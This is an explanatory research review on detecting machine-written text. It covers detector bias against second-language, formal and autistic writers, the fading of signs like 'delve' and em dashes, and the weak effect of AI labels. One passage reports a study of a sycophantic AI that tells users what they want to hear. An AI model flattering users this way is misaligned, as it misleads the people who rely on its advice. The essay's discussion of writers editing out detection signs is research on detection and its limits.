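Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and 100 of the essays are machine-written, which the school forbids. A reader catches 70% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 30% of the honest ones. That makes 70 correct accusations and 270 false ones, so 79% of the 340 accused students are innocent.

This reader judges 700 of the 1,000 essays correctly, which is fairly good by human standards. *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*, from TESOL, an association of English-language teachers, puts teachers' accuracy at about 70% at best. Most of the accusations are false because honest essays are nine times as common as machine-written ones. If half the essays were machine-written, the same reader would accuse 350 guilty students and 150 innocent ones, so 30% of the accusations would be false.

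An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between people. Suppose 200 of the 900 honest students write in a second language, and the reader flags 65% of their essays but only 20% of the others. The total is still 270 false accusations (130 plus 140), but a second-language writer is more than three times as likely to face one. Errors based on style tend to repeat, because a student whose writing looks machine-like will probably write the next essay the same way.

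### Software and second-language writers

Most of the evidence on whether some groups are wrongly accused more often than others concerns AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written. The best-known study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, April 2023), tested seven popular detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for speakers of other languages, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

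Liang and colleagues blame perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words, so many detectors take low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But so do people with a limited vocabulary. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false-alarm rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

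The comparison between the two sets of essays is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because the writers also differed in age and task. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The 61% figure describes those detectors in early 2023, and later tests of other software have mostly found smaller gaps.

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four freely available detectors on persuasive essays by American school students. The most accurate of them recognised 77% of the essays by English learners as human, compared with 85% of the others. That is a false-alarm rate of 23% against 15%, still a real disadvantage but nothing like 61% against 5%. For the other three detectors the gap was two to six points in the same direction. Two of the four recognised fewer than a quarter of either group's essays, so their main fault was that they flagged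 almost everyone. (Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, the company that owns the writing tool Grammarly.)

The gaps between dialects were larger. All four detectors recognised posts in standard American English as human more often than posts in Singaporean English or African American English. One detector recognised 97% of the standard American English posts, 35% of the Singaporean English posts and 71% of the African American English posts. The posts came from separate collections, though, so differences in topic or length may explain part of the gaps.

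How often second-language writers are wrongly flagged depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an academic editing company that employs one of the three researchers. They ran 13 detectors on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, and on professionally edited versions of the same manuscripts. The table shows the share of manuscripts that each of six detectors wrongly flagged.

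| Detector | Original manuscript | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so these figures don't measure bias. A detector that flags 99.9% of one group would probably flag most other people too. The test also included no machine writing, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. The study does show that the same corrections to the same paper can make one detector more likely to flag it and another less likely.

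### Careful native prose

The writers most at risk may now be people who write formal English very well. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) tested detectors on formal essays by native-speaking students and on *New York Times* articles. At its default setting, one detector flagged 70% of the essays and 33.5% of the articles. It gave the median essay a 99.5% probability of being machine-written, but typically gave about 10% to text that a model had written at a high "temperature", which makes the model's word choices more random.

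Essays by learners of English were easy to tell from machine text, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Smirnov concludes that the harm falls on formal prose and that it is a mistake to call it a bias against non-native writers.

Both this result and that of Liang and colleagues fit the idea that detectors penalise predictable writing, although the two seem to contradict each other. A learner's writing may be predictable because their vocabulary is small, and a careful native writer's because they know the conventions well. The effects of editing also fit. Richer vocabulary makes a text less predictable, and in the 2023 experiment it made detectors less likely to flag the text. Correct grammar makes a text more predictable, and in Smirnov's tests a light grammar correction raised a learner's AI score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about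 three times as much as correcting prose that was already fluent.

How often a detector wrongly flags formal human writing depends on its cut-off. When Smirnov set the detector to catch 90% of machine text of a kind it had trained on, it flagged only 5.5% of the formal essays. When it was set to catch 90% of the text from models it had not trained on, it flagged 69% of formal human writing. Smirnov argues this is unavoidable because predictability is the only sign that carries over from one model to the next. None of the 56 detectors in a wider comparison was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising text from unfamiliar models.

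That argument probably applies to only one way of building detectors. A detector that makes very few mistakes overall can't make many about any one sizeable group. Jiang, a research scientist at the testing organisation ETS, reports close to 100% accuracy for detectors that ETS developed to spot ChatGPT essays in the GRE, a graduate admissions test. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the best language model almost never flagged English texts written by people. Accurate detection is easier with long documents, and easier for a single exam than for any email or essay.

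### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported that others mistake their writing for AI's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, cite a university professor who was falsely accused over emails and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had misled her teacher. Both attributed the accusation to being autistic.

To test the idea on software, Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with similar personal stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length and several other features, they found the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

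The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to only four or five extra false alarms per 1,000 posts. The researchers tested only one detector, which predates ChatGPT, and had to guess who was autistic from where people posted. The cause is unclear, since posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, which should have made flags rarer. The study gives only weak support to the complaint about software, and it didn't test human readers, who were the accusers in at least one of the two cases above.

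### Human judges

Evidence on whether people accuse some groups more than others is much thinner. The most useful experiment would have teachers or editors judge honest texts by native and second-language writers without knowing who wrote which, but no one seems to have published one. The closest is a study by Liu and colleagues, who tested English instructors in China. The instructors wrongly flagged 20% to 25% of learners' essays, but they judged no essays by native speakers, so there is nothing to compare these rates with.

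In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested a different kind of bias, in which readers react to who the writer appears to be. They showed American adults press releases under the names and photographs of fictional freelancers, and asked whether each freelancer had used AI. Humans wrote all the press releases, though the researchers had made half of them wordier by hand to arouse suspicion.

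Participants suspected freelancers with East Asian names and faces 42.0% of the time, and those with White American names and faces 35.1% of the time. Writing style can't have caused this gap, because each participant saw both styles under both kinds of name. But the evidence for the gap is fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included style. In the other two experiments, participants suspected men more often than women (42.2% against 35.3%), and Black and White freelancers about equally (37.2% and 40.2%). Wordiness raised suspicion whatever the freelancer's race or nationality.

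Participants rated their willingness to hire a freelancer at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure a machine had. Some of this gap may come from readers suspecting AI because they already thought the writing was poor.

Peer review offers less direct evidence about professionals. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference where reviewers don't see authors' names. Papers with more authors from countries whose applicants to American universities must usually take an English test got lower ratings, more criticism of their writing and less praise for it. After ChatGPT appeared, the gaps narrowed slightly, though for most groups the change was within the margin of error. The analysis did not measure how clear the papers were, so some of the criticism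 may have been fair. Nor did it cover suspicions of AI use, which Lepp and Smith addressed only in their accompanying interviews.

### Errors or polish?

A second-language writer's email may look like a scam if it contains mistakes, and machine-written if software has corrected them. The first judgment is about deception and the second is about authorship, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

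Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 people involved in an academic conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several said that as reviewers they used to take grammatical errors as a sign of a non-native author, and a non-native author as a sign of weaker research. Now they also take flowery prose and words such as "delve" as signs of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT as a sign of a non-native author. One reviewer noticed the contradiction, saying, "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" The interviews show that some people reason this way, but a sample of 14 volunteers can't show how common it is.

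Two other small pieces of evidence suggest that writing well can arouse suspicion. In the Vermont survey by Morgenstern and colleagues, one student wrote that when someone's writing is "too good", people get sceptical and call it AI. *Non-Nativeness in AI-Generated Writing* describes an assessor of learners' English who read essays that ChatGPT had written in the style of learners. The assessor suspected AI in only one essay, because it was so fluent, and attributed the good grammar in the others to minor corrections with something like Microsoft Word. The assessor was right about that essay, but would also have suspected an honest learner who wrote as fluently. The assessor's response to the other essays suggests that learners can often make light corrections without being suspected of using AI.

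The effect of polishing a text on software detection depends on the detector, as the Wordvice manuscripts show. Translation seems riskier. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues in which 14 detection tools correctly classified 96% of texts that people wrote in English, but only 76% of texts that people wrote in another language and software translated. Someone who writes an honest letter in Portuguese and sends a software translation in English could therefore be more likely to be wrongly accused than a native English speaker.

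Errors plausibly make an honest message look like a scam, since people have heard for years that scammers can't spell, but this is largely an inference. The interviews concern scientific papers, where errors somewhat reduced readers' trust but led no one to suspect fraud. The phishing experiment by Francia and colleagues included no honest emails for people to misjudge. Errors may also fail to protect a writer from suspicion of using AI, because some readers take them as a sign of machine writing.

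Second-language writers' experience of being distrusted whether they leave errors in their writing or correct them is well documented, but there is little evidence on whether email readers consistently judge them this way. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same honest emails by second-language writers with the errors left in, corrected by a person, and corrected by a chatbot, then asking whether a machine wrote each one and whether it is a scam. The problem would be much less serious if readers stopped treating machine authorship as evidence of deception.

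### Accusations on record

Most accusations are impossible to check, because the text alone rarely proves who wrote it. The clearest cases involve other evidence. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a Johns Hopkins University teacher, Hahn, who had worked with a student on the outline and drafts of a paper. Hahn's detector, Turnitin, then flagged most of the finished paper. Over the semester, Hahn noticed that the tool flagged international students much more often than others. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum.

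In a survey by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, about 10% of teenagers said that someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. Klein (2024), in *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI to Cheat*, reports that the figure was 20% for Black teenagers, 10% for Hispanic ones and 7% for white ones. The figures are self-reported, and some students who did use AI might also say they were wrongly accused, but there is no obvious reason for Black students to do so nearly three times as often as white students.

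Neither of the tests above explains the gap. The most accurate detector that Basu and colleagues ran recognised 87% of Black students' essays and 86% of White students' as human, and Kadoma and colleagues' participants suspected Black freelancers slightly less than White ones. Other possible causes include schools that use detectors more often and teachers who trust some students less, but the survey figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

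Writers who learned a formal kind of English at school also complain that their writing is mistaken for a machine's. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had received an unsolicited email proposing a project, then noticed that it used the word "delve". Nigerians were among those who replied that the word is ordinary in the English they learned. Smirnov's results make it plausible that detectors would wrongly flag such writers, although the formal writers in those tests were native speakers. The evidence about human readers is mostly testimony. In *AI writing tools will not fix academia’s language discrimination problem*, Kucirkova, a professor in Norway, recalls being told by an academic reviewer that she "did not sound like a human".

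A few people can make many of the accusations. On the English Wikipedia, the three most active editors placed about 70% of the tags for suspected AI-generated text that Morgenstern and colleagues collected. If one of them relied on a bad sign, the mistake would affect thousands of pages. The same research suggests that accusing someone of using AI is sometimes a way to express disapproval. Some students who read a conversation containing the reply "this feels very chatgpt" took it as a rebuke for the other person's opinion rather than a claim about who had written it.

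Some readers seem to accuse a book of being machine-written because they have evidence, and others because they dislike the writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model classified 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging that a machine had written the book, but two of them made no such claim. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, eight pointed to the prose style, seven to shallow content and four to poor writing. Only seven cited something close to proof, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist.

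At least two of the accusations were certainly false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. One reviewer said the 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. The accusations against newer books are harder to judge, but the older books provide a rough control. Subtracting from the published totals shows that three of the 223 critical reviews of pre-2023 books alleged AI authorship (1.3%), compared with 35 of the 640 reviews of later books (5.5%).

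If reviewers were just using "AI" to mean bad writing, the accusation rates for older and newer books should be closer together. Some of the accusations against newer books are therefore probably right, particularly where several reviewers separately cited concrete evidence. But some reviews of the older books may predate ChatGPT, when reviewers were unlikely to suspect AI, so the 1.3% rate probably understates how often people now wrongly accuse human writers of using it.

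The study found no sign that the accusations hurt a book's bestseller rank. Books with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5, against 7.0 for the rest. However, every book in the sample was a bestseller, so the study would have missed any book whose sales had collapsed after an accusation.

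## How quickly do the signs go out of date?

By the time Paul Graham complained about "delve" in April 2024, scientists were starting to use the word less in their papers. A sign of machine writing can stop working because companies release new models that write differently, because people who use models learn the signs and remove them, or because people start to write more like machines.

Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of machine-written emails and 3% of human-written ones, which makes it ten times as common in machine text. That ratio falls to two if new models drop the phrase, or users delete it, and it appears in only 6% of machine-written emails. A reader who relies on it will then miss 94% of them. The ratio also falls to two if people start using the phrase in 15% of their own emails. The reader then catches as much machine text as before but wrongly suspects five times as many human-written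 emails.

### New models, new habits

Untrained readers in Clark and colleagues' study were right about 58% of the time with passages from GPT-2, but did no better than guessing with passages from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced little more than a year after GPT-2. Experience doesn't always prevent such a drop. One of the experts in Russell and colleagues' study caught nearly all of the articles by GPT-4o but missed most of those by o1-pro.

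The use of "delve" changed similarly over a few years. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that its use in scholarly databases rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 8.9% for "investigate". *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) followed 80 suspect terms for another year in the abstracts (opening summaries) of papers from MDPI, a large scientific publisher. The table shows the share of abstracts that contained five of them.

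| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

"Delve" was uncommon even at its peak, and by 2025 only about one abstract in 1,000 contained it. "Underscore" was still becoming more common, although many lists of suspect words also include it.

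Part of the reason is that newer models write differently. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". When asked for titles instead, they favoured "via" and "beyond", and both words became unusually common in the titles of real papers from 2025.

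Researchers can draw up new lists as the old words fade. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that use of a fixed list of 33 suspect words peaked in the journals' English abstracts in 2025 and fell in 2026. For the journals' Korean abstracts, the researchers drew up a list of 47 words that had become unusually common by 2026. At least one of them appeared in 60% of that year's Korean abstracts and in 26% of comparison abstracts on similar topics. Building that list required a statistical analysis of a large collection of abstracts, which few email readers could do themselves.

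The em dash has lasted longer than "delve" as a sign. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), which reports a rise in em dashes in US politicians' press releases, points out that standard keyboards have no key for the mark. Most people therefore have to make an extra effort to type one, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, people noticed models' habit of using em dashes around 2024, and young internet users began calling the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had put in more em dashes because users liked them, and added, "Now I think we have too many". In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would leave them out for users who asked, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025).

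The em dash still had some use as a sign after the announcement, since ChatGPT's behavior didn't change for everyone else. On the web pages that Pew Research Center sampled, em dashes fell from 5.8 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 4.6 in mid-2024, then more than doubled in frequency by the start of 2026. They therefore spread fastest after they had become notorious. Over the last six months of that period, the frequency of 27 words typical of AI fell slightly, from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000.

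The em dash's usefulness as a sign also depends on which company made the model. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) tested twelve models from five companies. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes at all, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words when told to avoid formatting such as headings and bullet points. That is about 16 times the rate on the web at the start of 2023. A reader who has learned to look for em dashes will do well with GPT-4.1 but mistake Llama's text for human writing.

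### How well old knowledge carries over

No training experiment described earlier taught people to recognise one generation of models and then tested them on the next. The closest evidence comes from a test of language models as detectors. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models from three generations each write 1,000 texts, typically of 150 to 300 words. Each model then judged all the machine texts and 1,000 human ones. The table shows the average accuracy of each generation of judges. Guessing would give 50%.

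| Judges | Text from 2023 to early 2024 models | Text from 2024–25 models | Text from 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 3.6% |

The judges from 2024–25 were about four percentage points less accurate on text from newer models. All the accuracy figures use the same human texts, so the whole drop came from judges missing more machine text. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from the average rates, fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. Most of their ability to recognise text from their own generation of models carried over to the next, but that ability was weak to begin with.

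Some failures were worse than the averages show. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, was right 61% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-3.5, but 41% of the time when they came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which is worse than flipping a coin. Knowledge of older models had become misleading for this newer one, much as signs of lying can reverse from one study to the next.

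The newest judges did far better than their predecessors on text of every age, including the newest, so detection improved faster than machine writing became harder to spot. But being out of date matters less for software, which a company can replace, than for a person who took a course two years ago. These judges were also not taught the signs, and their explanations may not reflect how they reached their verdicts, so they are only a rough stand-in for trained readers. Dedicated detection software may also generalize less well to text from unfamiliar models. In Smirnov's tests, a detector set to catch most of that text also flagged most formal human writing.

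### When writers know the signs

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) argue that writers, not new models, started the decline of "delve". They counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million scientific papers posted on arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Use of "delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to drop in April 2024, soon after two widely cited papers had named words of this kind as typical of ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, too late to explain the start of the drop. Meanwhile "significant", which Geng and Trotta had identified as another such word in a less noticed paper, became more common.

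The timing is good evidence that publicity mattered, at least among scientists. But, as Geng and Trotta acknowledge, "significant" is also so ordinary that nobody would suspect a text for containing it. This makes it hard to teach lasting signs, because the words most likely to survive publicity are those people already used often, which are weak evidence about any single message.

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, checked whether "delve" was a special case. They sampled 3,000 computer-science abstracts a month and found the 100 words whose frequency had changed most in each three-year period since 2014. Far more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier period, while words tied to research topics changed much less. They don't claim that writers caused the pattern, since newer models may use the words less.

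They also built a mathematical model of what writers do once readers penalise a sign. Each writer decides how much of a text to hand to a machine and how much to edit it afterwards, and tries to maximise:

quality of the text − penalty if flagged − cost of writing by hand − cost of removing the sign

In this model, the sign becomes more common (or at least no rarer) when language models arrive, and rarer (or at least no more common) once readers penalise it. Machine writing may still spread, even if the sign disappears. For example, a writer might find a chatbot's arguments slightly better than her own but write by hand because she dislikes its verbal tics. If readers start to penalise those tics, and her own prose contains some of them, she has to edit whichever version she submits. The chatbot's draft may then be the better starting point.

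The model assumes that writers know exactly what readers penalise. A published list of signs makes that assumption more accurate, because anyone, including a swindler, can use it as an editing checklist. The Wikipedia editors behind the best-known list seem aware of this risk. Lit Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* quotes them describing its entries as "potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself". Deleting the em dashes from an article with an invented source leaves the source in place and makes it harder to notice, and removing the stock phrases from a scam likewise leaves the deception intact.

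*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested in April whether a warning about AI detection changes how people write with a chatbot. Twenty-one people each wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve had seen a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. For each pair of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, 251 judges chose which a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

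Tabach calculates that chance would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 tries, but the calculation treats every comparison as independent even though they all concern the same 21 writers. Tabach also warned every other participant instead of choosing whom to warn at random. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the figure falls to about 52%. If judges saw all the pieces about equally often, roughly 1,800 comparisons remain, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

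It is also unclear what the judges noticed. The warned writers spent longer on the task, but most still pasted in much of the chatbot's text. Their pieces did not differ measurably from the others in features such as contractions, pronouns and sentence length. The experiment gives weak evidence that a warning makes writing seem more human, and no evidence that it does so by making people remove particular signs.

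### When people write like machines

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for machine vocabulary in speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's answer. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, excluding scripted episodes. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, a comparison series built to match the earlier trend. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt some of its words, which they still used after an unrelated task.

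This is the best evidence that people's own language is changing. A person who says "delve" on a podcast will probably also write it in an email, and a reader who learned in 2024 that the word is a sign of machine writing will wrongly suspect them.

Published writing is becoming more uniform too. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. To track change over time, they used Reddit stories, local news articles from the website Patch, and computer-science abstracts, starting in 2018. They scored each text for complexity and measured how much the scores varied between texts within each month.

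After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined in all three collections. It had already been declining in the abstracts, where the rate of decline nearly tripled. The change was mostly gradual, with a significant immediate drop only in the news articles. In the stories and abstracts, months with more machine-written text tended to precede months with less variation, which fits the idea that language models caused the decline. This link was not statistically significant in the news articles.

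In one experiment, researchers had three language models polish or rephrase texts written before ChatGPT. The texts kept their meaning, but in most tests their complexity varied less afterwards. Where the fall in variation was significant, it ranged from 21% to 50%. In one test the variation rose.

The measurements over time don't show that people who write unaided have changed, because the collections include text that machines wrote or edited. If a fifth of authors have a chatbot polish their work, and polishing cuts the variation among their texts by 35% without changing the average, variation across the whole collection falls by 7% even though nobody's own style has changed. The effect on a reader is still much the same, because a text that a person wrote and a chatbot polished is human-written but has some of the signs of machine writing.

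Polishing also blurs the differences between individual writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess personal traits from people's writing, and the programs did worse after a language model had rewritten it. Their score for guessing age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 that random guessing scored. If the same holds for private messages, a woman who knows how her brother writes will find it harder to spot someone impersonating him once he has a chatbot tidy his emails.

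Other evidence suggests that human and machine writing are not converging. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared human news articles from two different years with text from two generations of models. The journalists' grammar and vocabulary had changed little, while the newer models' text was less varied than the older models'. At least in news, the gap between people and machines may have widened. Pew's detector also flagged only about 1% of pages on American university and government websites at the start of 2026, so human writing there has not come to resemble machine text closely enough to be flagged often. This evidence is weaker, though, because many of those pages may date from before ChatGPT.

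### Keeping a course up to date

Some readers have kept up with new models without any training. The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' experts was almost always right, even though the set included articles by o1-pro. People who work with chatbots every day see each new model's habits, which a list of signs from last year can't include.

A course would have to imitate this by showing people fresh, labelled text from several companies' current models, next to recent human writing of the kind they receive. The human examples matter as much as the machine ones, because without them no one would notice that people had started using a sign in their own writing. Examples are also easier to replace than rules, since a teacher can use text from a new model before anyone has worked out what is different about it.

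Signs that depend on the overall pattern of a text may last longer than particular words. Repetition was a valid sign in the GPT-3 era and still seems to be one. Newer models' text is becoming less varied, which suggests that repetition will remain useful for a while. But it is hard to see in a message of 50 words.

The gain from a short course probably does not last long enough to be worth much. The better lessons in recognising machine-written text raised d′ by about 0.4. For someone who starts at zero and judges an equal mixture of human and machine texts, that is about 58 correct answers in 100 instead of 50. If the gain shrank by a third with the next generation of models, as the d′ of the 2024–25 judges did, the figure would be about 55. A teacher or website moderator who judges hundreds of texts might still find an hour's refresher worthwhile every year. For someone worried about scams,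 even the full gain would be worth very little, because most machine-written messages are honest.

An outdated sign can also do harm if people keep using it. If machines stop using em dashes but some people don't, readers who still treat the dashes as a sign of machine writing will mostly accuse human writers.

It is hard to keep a list of signs current while also checking that they are valid. In August 2026, the linguist Rodriguez Louro warned in *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* that a sign may stop working within a few months, and offered "quietly" and "genuinely" as newer ones. The evidence for "quietly" was suggestive at best, and nobody had rigorously studied "genuinely". "Delve" went from rare to its peak and into decline in less than two years, and the studies that counted its rise helped cause the decline. A course that doesn't wait for such counts will teach some signs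 that were never valid, but by the time the counts are available, the signs will often be fading already.

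## What protects people better than a list of signs?

Suppose signs never went out of date and every reader could see at a glance whether a machine had written a message. On the invented figures used earlier, knowing that a machine wrote it would raise the chance that it is a scam only from 1% to 1.6%. That knowledge could still protect people if it made them read more critically. Researchers can test this by telling readers that a machine wrote a text and seeing whether they believe it less.

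### Does it help to know that a machine wrote something?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans each read a machine-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some saw a label crediting the message to an expert AI model, some saw one crediting it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

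Labels identifying a chatbot as AI do no better. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, and by 13.1 points among people who saw both a notice that they were talking to an AI and the EU's label for AI-generated content. The experiment ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points, so at best the label cancelled less than a third of the persuasion. People had noticed the label, as 97.8% remembered it afterwards. A notice disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

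The first notice helps people judge authorship and the second comes closer to helping them judge deception, which is some evidence that warnings should be about intent. But naming the trick doesn't always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A basic notice that it was an AI changed nothing. Labels that described the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the system (d between −0.11 and −0.18) but did little to stop them following its advice.

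Older research was more favourable to labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written, and judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. People can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be swayed by it, which may explain part of the difference from newer findings.

These experiments tested arguments and advice, so they may also understate what a label could do against scams. A good argument for paying student-athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so readers can reasonably ignore the label. But whether to trust a message from a daughter asking for money depends on who sent it, and a reliable label marking it as machine-written would be a strong reason to ring her.

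### Recognising the machine and believing it anyway

Labels tell people that AI was involved. Rządeczka and colleagues tested whether people who work this out for themselves are harder to fool. They asked 99 Polish students to rate a conversation about exercise and mental health, then to say who they thought had created it. GPT-4 had generated all three versions of the conversation, and 61.6% of the students correctly answered that an AI was involved. These students found the conversation about as credible as the others did, rating it 4.11 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.18 for students who thought two people had written it and 4.10 for those who were unsure.

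Pooling the three conversations could hide an effect, because students recognised the AI most often in the accurate conversation (about 70%, against 48% and 67% for the two pseudoscientific ones), which they also found the most credible. If I adjust for this using the published averages, students who recognised the AI rated the same conversation about 0.2 points lower than those who did not. The study is also small enough that it could have missed a true difference of half a point.

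Content made a much larger difference. The accurate conversation scored 5.30 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73, and the one that invoked "stress toxins" and electromagnetic fields from muscles 3.36. Correctly identifying the author would not have helped students tell the three apart. Ordinary students who paid attention to what the text said could tell the good advice from the bad, but there was only one conversation of each kind, so something else about these texts may have helped them.

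### Labels that honest people obey

Labels also have drawbacks, mostly for honest senders. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, this happened even when participants already suspected AI use. Jakesch and colleagues found a narrower effect with Airbnb profiles. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), thinking that an AI had written a profile lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and machine profiles, and most inboxes now contain a similar mixture of messages.

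Scammers have no reason to add the label. Suppose the law required it, and all honest people obeyed but no scammers did. On the earlier figures, 4,950 of 10,000 messages would carry the label, all of them honest. The other 5,050 would include all 100 scams, so a message without the label would have about a 2% chance of being a scam. The label would be a sign of honesty, so readers would be wrong to distrust messages that carried it.

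In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. This last effect resembles the implied-truth effect that Pennycook and colleagues found with warnings on headlines, which persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. That is discouraging for teachers who hope to prevent false reassurance by explaining that many scams lack the usual signs.

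### Asking questions

Because cues fail to reveal lies, Levine concludes that people should judge what someone says and the context they say it in, instead of their demeanour. In an email, polish, tone and punctuation play a similar role to demeanour.

The most impressive evidence for judging content comes from airports. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent $900 million on a programme that trained security staff to look for 92 signs, according to Verschuere and colleagues. *Finding a needle in a haystack* reports a randomized trial at Heathrow and other European airports, in which the psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando compared screening based on suspicious signs with screening based on conversation. This is the airport experiment that Levine cites.

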